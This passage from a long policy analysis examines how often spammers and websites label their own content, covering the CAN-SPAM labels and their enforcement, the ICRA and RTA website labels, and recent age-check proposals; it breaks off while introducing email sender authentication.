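The best sample came from a large mailbox provider whose name the FTC kept confidential. In 2005 the provider checked two months of incoming sexual email, before its filters had removed any, and found the sexual-content label on 25%. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) gives this figure only in a footnote. In the main text the agency writes that it knows of no reliable statistics on compliance with the label.

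That caution is fair for each count on its own. Still, one in six, one in five and one in four are close together for figures that come from different mail. A rate of about a fifth is far below what Congress wanted, but about ten times the 2% for "ADV:".

Several things could explain the gap. The federal rule was the same everywhere, so no sender could claim to be unsure which state's law applied. Violators also faced possible prison time. The label may have harmed these senders less, because someone who wants pornography can look for the words "sexually explicit", whereas hardly anybody looks for advertisements. Part of the gap must also exist because the 2003 sample included mail that no state law covered. We can't tell from the counts how much each factor mattered.

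A sender who used the label could still be breaking the law. Only three of the researcher's 44 explicit messages had an informative subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out, so at least six of the nine labelled messages lacked one or more of these. This fits what Techdirt reported. The label was the easy part for these senders because, unlike a postal address, it doesn't reveal who they are.

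Sexual email became rarer. One large provider told the FTC that it made up 23% of incoming mail in January and February 2004, before the rule, and 6% in the same months of 2005. Other mail would have had to grow almost fivefold to produce that drop on its own, and the FTC thought that spam as a whole was levelling off. But the label can account for only a small part of the relief to recipients. If a quarter of the remaining sexual mail carried it, a filter could use the label to remove 1.5% of incoming mail, while sexual email's share of incoming mail had already fallen by 17 percentage points. The FTC thought prosecutions and better filters were the likely causes but did not claim to know how much each contributed.

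The FTC has nevertheless kept the sexual-content label. It put all its CAN-SPAM rules up for review in 2017 and decided in April 2019 to keep every one. The FTC's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Rule* (2019) bases that decision on the public comments. Of the 92 comments the agency considered, six asked for repeal and eleven others called the rules weak or useless. The agency's specific questions to the public were about other matters, such as how quickly a sender must act on an opt-out.

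### Compliance with the rest of the Act

The compliance figures that people quote most often from these years cover the CAN-SPAM Act's requirements for all commercial email, not labels. Those requirements include an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. These are declarations too, and in some respects more useful than labels, since the authorities can use a true address to find the sender.

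MX Logic (2005), a company that filtered email for businesses, checked a random 10,000 unsolicited advertisements every week from January 2004. Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reported that MX Logic's figure rose from 4% in October 2004 to 6% in November and 7% in December. By April 2006 it had fallen to 0.5%, according to Dark Reading's *MX Reports Email Security* (2006). Another filtering company, Commtouch, published its own counts, which appear in Internet News' *The Deadly Duo* (2004).

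| When | Who counted | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | Commtouch, in Internet News | The Act's requirements | 5% |
| April 2004 | MX Logic, in Internet News | The Act, except that the subject line need not match the message | 12% |
| June 2004 | Academic researcher, five mailboxes | Informative subject line, street address, working opt-out | 14.3% |
| July 2004 | MX Logic, in Government Technology | The Act as a whole | 0.54% |
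| December 2004 | MX Logic, in Government Technology | The Act as a whole | 7% |
| January–June 2005 | MX Logic | The Act as a whole | 4% |
| April 2006 | MX Logic, in Dark Reading | The Act as a whole | 0.5% |
| September–October 2006 | Academic researcher, two mailboxes | Informative subject line, street address, working opt-out | 5.7% |

These counts all show that most spam broke the law, but otherwise they differ widely. The researcher's figure for June 2004 is 26 times MX Logic's for July. Much of that gap must come from what each counted as compliance. The researcher's test was easier to pass because it did not check for forged sender information, which an ordinary user can't see. But it was stricter than the law on subject lines. The Act forbids misleading ones, while the researcher failed any that did not reveal the product, such as "out?" on an advertisement for an online pharmacy,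 which is uninformative but not clearly misleading. The researcher also failed the few messages that gave a post office box instead of a street address, though the FTC later ruled that a properly registered box was acceptable.

The samples were also biased in different ways. The researcher left out obvious frauds, such as fake messages from banks, reasoning that they were not really selling anything. The resulting compliance rate therefore covers advertisers and excludes some of the most harmful senders.

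MX Logic's figure has the opposite problem. Dark Reading describes it as a share of the unsolicited commercial email that the company filtered, and a filter is more likely to catch lawbreakers than lawful advertisers. This can make the measured compliance rate much too low. Suppose 1,000 advertisements come from lawful firms that all comply, and 9,000 come from spammers, of whom 1% comply. The true rate is 10.9%. If the filter catches 95% of the spammers' messages and 10% of the lawful ones, the sample is drawn from 8,650 messages, of which about 186 comply, and the measured rate is 2.1%. Drawing 10,000 messages a week instead of 1,000 does not correct this. MX Logic also sold the remedy for the problem it was measuring, which is a reason to want more detail about its methods than a press release gives.

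The fall the researcher found, from 14.3% to 5.7%, is too large to put down to chance in the choice of messages. The share of messages with informative subject lines held steady at just under half, but working opt-outs dropped from 35.5% of messages to 11.5%, and street addresses from 33.8% to 10.4%. In 2004 a quarter of the advertisements had an opt-out link that did not work. By 2006 only 1.4% did, and 87% offered no opt-out. Many spammers seem to have imitated compliance at first and then stopped. But the 2006 sample no longer included the three Yahoo accounts, so some of the change may reflect which spammers mailed which addresses. A single prolific spammer can also send a large share of the messages in one person's inbox, so the 801 messages are worth fewer than 801 independent observations.

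FTC staff got a very different result from online retailers. They listed 100 leading ones, signed up for their mailings with three new email accounts, waited six weeks and then asked them to stop. Of the retailers tested, 89% honoured all three requests. Every retailer that sent mail had clearly told recipients how to opt out.

This does not contradict the spam counts, because the FTC counted companies and the others counted messages. Suppose that 95 lawful firms send 1,000 advertisements each and five spammers send a million each. Then 95% of senders comply, but they send fewer than 2% of the messages. Nearly every sender a law was likely to reach can therefore comply without much change to what arrives in the inbox.

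The 89% is weaker evidence of whether those retailers would have used a warning label. A shop loses almost no sales by removing someone who has asked to leave a mailing list, because that person was unlikely to buy. It might lose customers by putting "ADV:" on every message. Respectable senders complied unevenly even with easy requirements. An early review of mail from established marketers and publishers found an unsubscribe mechanism in more than 95% of it but a postal address in only 56%.

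None of these counts had a comparison group, such as mail to a country without the rule or mail from before the rule. They can show how many messages complied at a given time, but not whether the law caused anyone to comply or reduced harm to recipients.

### The FTC's case against a federal "ADV:" label

Congress had also asked the FTC either to plan a national label for commercial email or to explain why it advised against one. The agency interviewed people from 19 organisations, ordered nine mailbox providers to hand over details of their spam and filters, and received 104 public comments on labelling. Of the 47 comments from industry, 40 opposed any label, while more than half of the 57 from individuals were broadly in favour.

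In June 2005 the FTC recommended against the label. It expected lawful firms to use "ADV:" and lawbreakers not to, so filters would catch the wrong mail. It also objected that a filter could read the label only after the provider had paid to receive the whole message. A mail server learns the sender's and recipient's addresses at the start of a delivery but receives the subject line with the rest of the message. Engineers from the IETF said that if Congress insisted on a label, it should go in its own header. The FTC also thought the label was becoming less necessary, since Microsoft said its filter now blocked 95% of the spam sent to Hotmail.

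All the available counts support the claim about outlaws. The claim about lawful firms has weaker support. If Hughes's recollection is right, the state laws had not produced visible labelling by established advertisers. A single national rule would have removed the confusion over state borders, which is some reason to expect more labelling, but the FTC offered no count to show that a federal law would produce it.

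In his dissent, Jon Leibowitz reviewed the record in Congress and concluded that the label's sponsors had always intended it for lawful advertisers. The opposition supports this conclusion, because it came chiefly from legitimate marketers, who worried that people would not read mail marked "ADV:" and threatened to block the whole Act over the label. Leibowitz also cited a survey, quoted in the Senate, in which 82% of respondents regarded unsolicited bulk email as spam even when it came from a legitimate business.

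He argued that the success of filters supported the label, though the majority had drawn the opposite conclusion. As filters stop more of the fraud, lawful advertising makes up more of what is left. If 900 frauds and 100 lawful advertisements arrive and the filter stops 95% of the frauds, 45 frauds reach the inbox along with the advertisements, which are then 69% of the unwanted mail there. A label that only lawful firms use would cover most of that mail but would do nothing about the 45 frauds.

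Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour shared much of Leibowitz's sympathy for people who wanted no advertising at all, but voted with the majority because consumers already had filters that could block it. That is a reasonable answer for people willing to set up filters, but a fixed label would have been less work for everyone else.

Leibowitz could point to the FTC's own findings to answer the concern that providers would filter out honestly labelled mail. Only one provider, United Online, said for certain that it had used "ADV:" as one basis for filtering. AOL, Earthlink and the smaller Aristotle had chosen not to, and AT&T and MCI were not sure whether they had. Leibowitz saw no reason why a federal label should change their minds. The FTC had made a similar argument to the Center for Democracy and Technology a year earlier, saying that a label that makes filtering easier would not necessarily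 lead every provider to filter.

But the providers' restraint is weaker evidence than Leibowitz made it out to be. Perhaps one spam message in fifty carried the "ADV:" label, so a provider had almost nothing to gain by looking for it. If a federal law had put the label on most lawful advertising, customers might have asked for a button to remove it all, and providers would have had a reason to supply one. Such a button would have hurt advertisers badly and suited many recipients, but fraudulent messages would still have arrived as before.

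## Enforcement records: who could be found and fined for not labelling

A labelling law might help prosecutors even if spammers ignore it, because a missing "ADV:" in a subject line is easier to prove than fraud. Arizona's legislators expected their law to simplify investigations for this reason, and some of the people the FTC interviewed in 2005 called the label an extra "hook", meaning one more violation to charge.

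### Twenty states, one judgment

FTC staff contacted the attorney general's office in each of the 20 states that had passed a labelling law. Only California had won a case. Its complaint alleged breaches of nearly every part of the state's spam law, including the labelling requirement, and the court imposed a $2 million penalty and an order against further violations. We can't tell how much of the penalty was for failing to label.

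Missouri filed two cases that included label violations but could not deliver the court papers to the defendants. Six other states said that the CAN-SPAM Act overrode their laws before they could file anything, so cases were lacking partly because the laws were in force so briefly. But state officials also stressed how hard it was to find out who the spammers were and where they lived.

Court records leave out violators whom nobody identified, so they don't show how likely a violator was to be punished. If the California defendant was one of 50 spammers breaking the state's law, the chance of punishment was 2% and the expected fine was $40,000. If there were 5,000 such spammers, the expected fine was $400, which few of them would have noticed.

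### Why a missing label does not lead to its sender

The FTC objected to the "hook" because investigators already had plenty of violations to charge but lacked the sender's name. A missing label does not help them find it.

According to the FTC's *A CAN-SPAM Informant Reward System* (2004), investigators can try to trace spam through the message's header, but spammers forged sender addresses, passed mail through badly configured servers, or sent it from other people's infected computers. Industry experts estimated that as much as 90% of spam was untraceable, though nobody had done a definitive study. A single spam case could take dozens of legal demands for records, while a telemarketing fraud case often took one or none.

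The other way is to trace the payments. An advertisement has to include a way to buy, so investigators can start from the seller's website and work back to whoever sent the mail. The FTC found that this worked better, although some spammers used stolen credit cards or foreign banks to hide their payments.

After finding a sender, the agency still had to prove that a particular person knew about or controlled the scheme, and then collect any penalty. The CAN-SPAM Act allowed penalties of up to $11,000 per violation, but courts had to consider what a defendant could afford, and many spammers had few assets or had hidden them.

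The FTC therefore concluded that an "ADV:" rule would mainly add a possible charge against senders who were generally law-abiding and easy to find.

### Lessig's bounty

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Stanford, proposed a way to find spammers who did not label their email. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Label/Bounty Spam Legislation* (2003) quotes the plan, which he published in September 2002. Unsolicited commercial email would have to carry "ADV:" in the subject line, and the first person to track down a violator and give proof to the FTC would receive $10,000, paid by the spammer. In January 2003 Lessig promised to resign if Congress passed such a law and it did not substantially reduce spam. He named the journalist Declan McCullagh to judge whether it had worked. McCullagh accepted in *Larry Lessig bets his job on spam law* (2003), but guessed that Congress was more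 likely to restrict sexually explicit spam than to require "ADV:".

The label and the bounty depended on each other. Lessig later told the FTC that he had recommended a reward only if the law also had certain features, including a label, so that volunteers could easily recognise illegal mail. The bounty would pay them to search for the sender. The plan aimed to raise the sender's chance of being caught rather than the fine.

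Representative Zoe Lofgren presented a bill based on the idea at Stanford in April 2003. But the CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed that December, neither required a general label nor created a bounty. It told the FTC to report on a general label and to set out a system for paying the first person to identify a violator at least 20% of any penalty collected. Lessig's bet was never settled, and McCullagh had guessed correctly, since the Act required a subject-line label only for sexual material.

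In its report on rewards, the FTC considered who might come forward. Ordinary recipients were already sending it 300,000 pieces of spam a day, which showed that violations had occurred but seldom who was behind them. Skilled volunteers, the people Lessig had in mind, could link one batch of spam to another and often suspected the right person. But their evidence was usually guesswork that a court would not accept, and they had no power to make a bank or internet provider open its records.

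That left insiders, such as a spammer's business partners, who had the evidence but risked losing their income, being prosecuted and facing revenge. The FTC thought it would take $100,000, and sometimes $250,000, to persuade them. According to CRN's *FTC Report Recommends Bounty For Spammers*, the FBI was offering $50,000 for tips leading to the arrest of any one of most of its ten most wanted fugitives. A 20% share of the money collected from a spammer would reach $100,000 only if the government collected $500,000, which was unlikely. The FTC therefore advised that any reward should come from public funds and depend on a final court order instead of on money collected. It called the benefits "unclear" and did not recommend for or against a reward.

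### Charging the companies that paid

The FTC had more success when it stopped looking for the sender and pursued the website being advertised. Many pornographic websites paid outside marketers, called affiliates, a commission for each new subscriber. Affiliates who sent spam could hide much more easily than the websites, which subscribers had to be able to find and pay.

The CAN-SPAM Act applies to anyone who "initiates" a message, including anyone who intentionally pays or induces another person to send it on their behalf (*United States of America v. Cyberheat, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2007). Several people can therefore be responsible for the same email.

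In July 2005, a month after advising Congress not to require an "ADV:" label, the FTC announced charges against seven companies whose affiliates had sent sexual email without the required label, a postal address or a clear way to opt out. FTC attorney Jon Kraden told ABC News, in *FTC Cracks Down on Sex Spam*, that going after the companies that paid for the spam would bring "the most bang for our buck". The FTC found the companies by searching spam that consumers had forwarded and with help from Microsoft, which kept email accounts to catch spam.

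An earlier case, which the FTC had filed that January, included both a network of companies and one of the affiliates it had hired.

| Defendant | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global Net Solutions and associates | Paid affiliates | $621,000 settlement |
| One of their affiliates | Marketed the sites | $79,018 default judgment |
| BangBros.com | Paid affiliates | $650,000 settlement |
| MD Media | Paid affiliates | $238,743 settlement |
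| APC Entertainment | Paid affiliates | $220,000 settlement |
| Pure Marketing Solutions and Internet Matrix Technology | Paid affiliates | $50,000 settlement |
| TJ Web Productions | Paid affiliates | $465,000 settlement |
| Cyberheat | Paid affiliates | $413,000 settlement |
| Impulse Media | Paid affiliates | Jury found it not responsible |

The six settlements from the July 2005 group total about $2.04 million. When the FTC announced the Cyberheat settlement, it gave the total as "over $1.6 million", which is roughly the sum of the other five.

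The monitoring terms may matter more than the money. According to the FTC, Global Net Solutions had to collect identifying information about its affiliates before each email campaign, check a sample of new subscribers to confirm that affiliates had followed the rules, and set up a complaint system. TJ Web Productions had to warn affiliates that a violation would end their contract and forfeit their pay. An affiliate who doesn't fear a federal agency may still fear losing a commission, and the company can withhold it without knowing the affiliate's real name because it already tracks who brought in each subscriber.

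The government alleged that ten Cyberheat affiliates sent 642 illegal emails and earned $209,120 in commissions within a year. It also alleged that Cyberheat received about 400 complaints over the same period, some 300 of them about a single affiliate, which would have been enough to identify the worst offender without an investigation. At $11,000 per email, the maximum penalty would have been about $7.1 million. Cyberheat settled for 6% of that, which was still about twice the affiliates' commissions.

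Impulse Media refused to settle, and its case tested how far this kind of liability goes. The company gave affiliates up to half of what their subscribers paid, and supplied them with pictures and technical help. Its contract banned spam, and the company could document dropping twelve affiliates for breaking the ban. The government argued that it did not matter whether Impulse had wanted its affiliates to use email at all.

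In *United States of America v. Impulse Media Group Inc* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected that argument. To win an order against Impulse, the government had to prove that the company intended its affiliates to send commercial email, but not that it knew they were breaking the labelling rule. The judge thought a jury could reasonably decide either way, since the ban might be sincere or a "sham" to provide legal cover. The jury unanimously cleared the company, according to Chief Marketer's *Stunner*.

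After that verdict, a company had some reason to formally ban spam but not check closely whether its affiliates were sending it. Impulse's contract even let it keep the commissions of any affiliate it expelled for spamming. The settlements required the companies that signed them to monitor their affiliates, but did not bind other companies.

The FTC's announcements also don't show whether the fines changed anyone's behaviour, because they record only penalties and promises. An affiliate that lost one contract could have started labelling, given up, or moved to another website. The fall in sexual email at one large provider came before any of these settlements, and the academic count from autumn 2006 is too small to show an effect.

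### Cutting off the payments

Researchers, like prosecutors, could follow the money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what spammers needed to make money from drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Over three months they gathered nearly a billion web links from spam. They then visited the sites, identified the sales organisation behind each one, and placed more than 100 orders. Their card issuer helped them identify the bank that received the money for 76 of the purchases.

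Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer could replace a web address for about a dollar, but a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months and found only one new bank.

The 95% figure depends on the assumption that each sales organisation used the same bank for all its sites, which held in nearly all the test purchases. It also covers only three kinds of goods. Someone who steals passwords by email doesn't need a bank account that accepts card payments. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

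A company whose product was being counterfeited would buy a copy, see which account took the payment, and complain to the card network, which could fine the seller's bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organisations for two years and obtained the dates of these complaints. Nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

The sellers themselves were harder to stop. McCoy and colleagues compared what happened after accounts stopped being used, for 48 accounts with complaints and 185 without.

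| What happened to the next purchase | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints seem to have driven sellers to other banks much more often than out of business, but a move could still be expensive. Banks commonly withheld 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who was forced out could lose that money, sometimes more than $1 million.

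One software maker pursued every organisation selling pirated copies of its products, and complained again whenever one opened a new account. After complaints, 38% of the software sellers' accounts led to no further successful purchase, compared with 18% of accounts that drew no complaints. Only 16 software accounts drew complaints, so chance could explain the gap, and a Latvian bank that several sellers used collapsed at about the same time. But the sellers' own messages support the researchers' view that persistence made a difference. One wrote in a private forum that all the pirated-software programmes had closed. Drug sellers faced a less thorough campaign and mostly survived. Fourteen drug-selling organisations telephoned buyers to check their orders, which made undercover purchases more difficult.

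These researchers did part of what the FTC had thought volunteers could not do. They still couldn't name a spammer in court, but they could identify a bank, and the card networks could act on that without a trial and without waiting for the seller to label anything.

However, the sellers usually did declare their type of business correctly, through a code that every card payment carries. Levchenko and colleagues found the correct code on all their software purchases and 85% of their pharmacy purchases, even though the spam-advertised shops were selling pirated programs and counterfeit drugs. They suggest that a key reason was the large fines Visa imposed on banks that let risky sellers use a false code. Honest pharmacies used the same code as illegal ones, so it did not reveal which were illegal. But card issuers could have combined it with the name of the seller's bank to refuse suspicious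 payments, as the researchers proposed.

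## A case history: labels that websites put on themselves

Website owners in the late 1990s could leave a label off their pages without risking a fine or worse treatment from banks and mailbox providers. Their behavior shows who declares when there is almost no punishment or reward involved. Very few sites were labelled, but most of the unlabelled ones had nothing to hide, and pornographic sites were labelled more often than any other kind.

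In March 1996 Tim Berners-Lee, who created the web, predicted that within a year most systems for controlling access to web pages would use PICS, a new common format for labels, according to MIT News' *Personal rating system available on Web* (1996).

### From questionnaire to filter

PICS specified only how to write a label and how a browser could obtain it. A site's owner could put the label in the page, or the site's server could send it with the page. Resnick and Miller also described a "label bureau", a separate server that a browser could query about any address.

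Other organizations had to decide what the labels would describe. The Recreational Software Advisory Council, which had started by rating video games, adapted its scales to the web as RSACi, and Microsoft built them into Internet Explorer. ICRA then took over from RSACi with money from the European Union. Archer worked on ICRA's technology from 2000 to 2008.

ICRA replaced the sliding scales with yes-or-no questions. A site's owner filled in a questionnaire on ICRA's website, stating whether the site contained, for example, bare breasts or gambling. A program turned the answers into code, which the owner pasted into the site's pages. One label could cover every address that began the same way, but a label for Yahoo's main address did not cover its search page or its British site.

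Parents had to install a small file in their browser and then choose what to block. ICRA's own filter required a decision on each of 46 items. ICRA had hoped that churches, child-welfare groups and film-rating boards would publish ready-made settings, so that parents could pick an organisation they trusted. Hardly any appeared. The Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, produced one, and an academic produced another that blocked only sites showing people smoking. The film boards refused because a single bad page getting through would have damaged their reputation.

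### Why so few sites labelled

People constantly asked ICRA how many sites carried its labels. The staff could not say, because ICRA never had the equipment to crawl the web and count them. About a hundred people a day used the questionnaire, but only a fraction of them ever pasted in the code, and many of those soon took it out. Although the database held some 100,000 sites, Archer would be surprised if the number of labelled sites ever reached 10,000.

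Archer (2010) calls that figure a "personal best guess" in *Experiences from the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA)*. It comes from one insider with something at stake. Archer accepts part of the blame for ICRA's failure, and once persuaded its German partners to repair a faulty filter when most of them wanted to build a new one. The 2009 account recommends constant monitoring of labels, and Archer's employer at the time sold tools that could help with it. Still, much of the account embarrasses both ICRA and Archer, who would have liked labelling to work. The conclusion does not depend on the exact number, because even 100,000 sites would have been a tiny part of the web.

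Most of the companies on ICRA's board never labelled their sites. The subject came up at nearly every board meeting Archer attended, and each representative promised to see what could be done. Technical managers told Archer they could add a label but would have to clear it with another department, and then did not get back in touch. One board member worked for years to get her company's site labelled, but the scheme had ended by the time she succeeded.

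These companies knew about the scheme and had no reason to hide from it. But they gained nothing from a label, because hardly any parents used a filter that could read it. Parents had little reason to use such a filter while so few sites had labels.

The software made matters worse. Member companies paid for ICRA's first filter in instalments of about £30,000, far too little for a consumer product, and more than one user had to wipe a hard drive to remove it. Microsoft kept the old RSACi filter in its browser but never made the upgrade ICRA had hoped for. By 2006 nobody who had worked on the filter was still at Microsoft, and the company asked ICRA whether it knew how the filter worked.

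Archer doubts that better software would have saved the scheme. Internet providers found very little demand for filtered access, and Archer believes that very few parents would have used a label-based filter even if every site had carried a label. This is speculation, but *Report from the IAB/W3C Workshop on Age-Based Restrictions on Content Access* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2026) records that some participants at the October 2025 workshop also remarked on the low adoption of parental controls, even where they were available.

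ICRA once rewarded people for labelling, more or less by accident. For $100 a year, a web designer or small company could become an associate member and get a link from ICRA's website, provided its own site carried a label. Google ranks a page partly by the links that lead to it, and ICRA's site ranked very high, so the link was worth far more than $100. About 400 members joined, many of them adult sites. Another child-safety organisation then objected to the links to adult sites, so ICRA put a page of questions in front of the list of member links. The list's Google ranking collapsed, and most members did not renew and quickly removed their labels.

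This episode is the closest thing to an experiment in Archer's account. Labeling a site was as easy as before, but the labels disappeared when the reward ended.

### What to do with everything unlabelled

An invented example shows how little a filter could do with so few labels. Suppose the web has 40,000 pornographic sites and 960,000 harmless ones, and that 2,000 of the pornographic sites and 8,000 of the harmless ones label themselves accurately. The table compares this web with one where 36,000 of the pornographic sites label themselves and none of the harmless ones do.

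| Sites with labels | Filter's treatment of unlabelled sites | Pornographic sites a child can open | Harmless sites a child can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pornographic, 8,000 harmless | Allow | 38,000 of 40,000 | All 960,000 |
| 2,000 pornographic, 8,000 harmless | Block | None | 8,000 of 960,000 |
| 36,000 pornographic, no harmless | Allow | 4,000 of 40,000 | All 960,000 |
| 36,000 pornographic, no harmless | Block | None | None |

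So few sites carry ICRA labels that a parent who allows unlabelled sites leaves 95% of pornography accessible, while blocking unlabelled sites also blocks more than 99% of the harmless web.

ICRA hoped to get around this problem by persuading the 100 most popular sites to label themselves. Because most visits go to a small number of sites, a parent could then have blocked every unlabelled site and still left a child much of what children look at. This plan used the label as a sort of credential. It needed the cooperation of large companies that had nothing to gain, and ICRA never came close to getting it.

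Harmless sites don't need a warning label. If nine in ten pornographic sites carry one, a parent can allow all unlabelled sites and still block most pornography. The 4,000 pornographic sites without a label hardly matter for a young child who might follow a bad link by mistake, but they are more than enough for a teenager who is looking for pornography.

In the 2010 slides, Archer objects that a parent still needs a way to sort the unlabelled sites. That requires software that can classify pages automatically, and a parent who has it may as well use it for everything. But a filter can read an existing label with almost no computation, and doing so may catch a page that the software has misjudged. Archer allows for this in the 2009 account, describing labels as one possible piece of evidence for a filter that must also work without them.

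### Why pornographic sites were willing

Archer says deliberate mislabelling was very rare, and thinks this is because adult sites do not want children as visitors and family sites do not want to be mistaken for something else.

The evidence for this is thin. ICRA did not routinely check labels and mostly heard about false ones from complaints. Few people used the filter, so a false label could go unnoticed for years. Sites also had little reason to lie, because they could usually get past the filter by leaving the label off. If many parents had blocked all unlabelled sites, some sites might have started to lie.

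Honest owners also had trouble labelling their sites accurately. The British Home Office published a report on attitudes to drugs that quoted members of the public swearing. Like most organisations, the Home Office used one label for its whole site. Declaring bad language would have given a false impression of a government website, but denying it would have been untrue.

Archer gives no figure for how much more often adult sites labelled themselves than other sites did, but the difference makes commercial sense. A child without a credit card cannot buy a subscription, and may bring complaints from parents or legal trouble. The label also shuts out adults at work, since employers are the main buyers of filters, and a site that lives on advertising may lose some paid views. But these losses are small for many commercial sites, so they are not adversarial actors in keeping children out. Senders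 of sexual spam, who made their money by reaching people who had not asked for it, labelled only about a fifth of their messages, even though the law required labels.

The American adult industry eventually made its own label. Some companies found ICRA's detailed questions a burden, so a trade group, the Free Speech Coalition, worked with the child-protection organisation ASACP on a single tag meaning "Restricted to Adults" (RTA). The tag is identical on every site and contains a long, meaningless string of digits that gives filters something distinctive to look for. Archer calls it technically naive but admits that it seems to have succeeded where ICRA failed, since filter makers adopted it.

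In August 2025, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026, *Papers, Please*) downloaded the home pages of 780,391 popular websites from three American states. They found the tag on between 5,230 and 5,788 of them, depending on the state they downloaded from. They had no count of all adult sites, so they do not say what share of adult sites this is.

Their data do allow a rough estimate for one small group, the sites that used an outside company to check visitors' ages in Georgia. About 800 of these carried the tag. A commercial classification service identified another 123 as adult sites without it, which would mean that 87% of the adult sites were tagged. But the service failed to classify some sites and gave others vague categories. It may have missed about 200 untagged sites that seem to belong to a single pornography company, Multi Media. If it missed all of them, the share falls to 71%.

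Even the lower figure is probably too high for adult sites in general, because companies that follow an age-check law are also more likely to label their sites. The figure would also drop sharply if one other company, Hammy Media, removed its tags, because it appears to own most of the tagged sites in the group.

Many sites that added the tag did not check visitors' ages. Minocha and colleagues' software detected age checks on about 14% of tagged sites in Georgia and Texas, where state law requires them on many adult sites. When the researchers examined 200 tagged sites in Georgia by hand, they found checks on 48, or 24%. An age check costs the site money and can drive away adults, whereas the tag is free and affects only people who use a filter.

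### Attempts to make labels compulsory

The RTA tag came out of a dispute over compulsory labelling. Supporters of ".xxx", a new web domain for pornography, argued that it would increase labelling because anyone with a site there would have to label all their sites, including those on other domains. Many in the industry feared that the government would then force all adult material onto the domain. The Free Speech Coalition replied that many adult sites already used ICRA's labels, and then helped to create a simpler label, the RTA tag. Archer judges that the industry designed the tag to meet its own political needs. So the tag was voluntary, but the threat of a law probably helped to bring it about.

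In April 2006 Alberto Gonzales, then US attorney general, asked Congress to require warning labels on commercial websites with sexually explicit pages, and to allow prison sentences for owners who left them off. Congress did not pass the proposal. The law would have been easiest to enforce against established American companies, many of which had their own reasons to label. It could also have reached some careless owners, but foreign sites could have ignored it. The owner of a sex-education site would have had to decide whether the law applied, and a cautious one might have added the label and been blocked by filters.

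Some recent laws put the duty on device makers instead. *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*, by the engineer Eric Rescorla in Educated Guesswork, describes a Utah law that requires devices to contain a filter and to switch it on when the user gives a child's age. Parents no longer have to find the filter and turn it on, which was one of ICRA's problems. But the law covers only the manufacturer's own browser and search engine, and Rescorla points out that users can download other software.

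Laws that place duties on adult sites could also give owners who want to avoid those duties a reason to remove the tag. Minocha and colleagues treated the tag as evidence that a site was probably subject to the age-check laws, and a prosecutor could do the same. There is no sign of owners removing it yet. Minocha and colleagues found the tag on slightly more of the top million sites in August 2025 than the estimate they cite from that March, which was about 5,000. The two counts are only five months apart, so they can't rule out a later decline.

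### The idea returns in 2025

In October 2025 the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet standards, and the World Wide Web Consortium held a workshop on keeping children away from adult material. Archer's essay for the workshop warns against relying on voluntary labels alone. Filters already combined lists of sites with automatic analysis of pages, and Archer thought blocking pornography that way was "really not that hard".

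Other contributors proposed narrower uses for labels. In *Device-based Age Verification*, VanderSloot (2025) proposed that browsers respond to two existing signals, the device's content settings and the site's own description of its content. A child's device could then block a tagged page without anyone uploading an identity card or a photograph of their face. VanderSloot works for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which had told the FTC that a compulsory label on sexual email would not work, also favoured website labels. CDT's *Standards-based approaches to help keep kids away from adult content online* (2025), by Nick Doty and Aliya Bhatia, recommends starting work on standards for them now.

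Aylo, which owns Pornhub, also asked for age checks on the device, as Cooke and Bain explain on its behalf in *Protecting Minors Online*. Aylo has an obvious interest in moving the work away from its own websites, which makes its advice less impartial but also suggests that it would cooperate. According to the abstracts published by IAB/W3C (2025), two other contributors, Thibault Meunier and Marwan Fayed, saw a use for such controls among adults who do not want to come across this material unexpectedly. If they are right, demand for the controls would not come only from parents.

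Mozilla has since built a version of VanderSloot's idea into Firefox 146 as an experimental feature, documented in its *Add support for &lt;meta name="rating"&gt; behind a pref*. One setting blocks every page with the rating tag, and another blocks those pages only when the device's parental controls are on. Parents no longer have 46 decisions to make, and harmless sites do not have to label anything. This removes several of the obstacles that defeated ICRA, but the feature still has to be switched on, and it does not block adult sites without the tag.

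Rescorla is less confident than Archer about filters that work without labels. Lists of adult sites block some harmless pages and miss some pornographic ones, and a device cannot easily control what every program displays. How much reading a label would help depends on how many of the sites that filters miss carry one, and neither Archer nor Rescorla gives error rates that would settle this.

If the age check moved from the device to the website, it would still depend on honest declarations. Nottingham and Thomson describe the usual arrangement, in which a website sends visitors to an outside company that checks their age. The website still decides whether its own material needs an age limit, so a site that wants to avoid the rule can decide that its material doesn't need one. The workshop participants did not try to agree on which arrangement was best.

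Archer's 2025 paper also argues that pornography is the wrong focus, because scams, coercion and the manipulation of vulnerable people are more dangerous. People who do these things would lose their victims if they labelled themselves honestly, so they don't have the commercial reasons that lead many pornographic sites to use the tag.

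## Before-and-after comparisons: what happens when staying undeclared has a cost

Website owners lost nothing by leaving off ICRA's label, because hardly anyone treated unlabelled sites worse than labelled ones. Gmail and a number of governments have since introduced rules that put people who stay undeclared at a disadvantage. Gmail rejects bulk mail whose senders do not prove which domain it comes from. In half of the American states and in the United Kingdom, adult websites must treat every visitor as a child until the visitor proves otherwise. These rules have known start dates, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after.

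### How a mailbox provider checks a sender

An email has two sender addresses, and the original design of email lets a sender type anything into either. The recipient sees one in the "From" line. The sending machine gives the other, the return address, to the receiving server at the start of delivery. Three checks now make forgery harder, and all use the Domain Name System, a public directory where domain owners can publish information about their domains.

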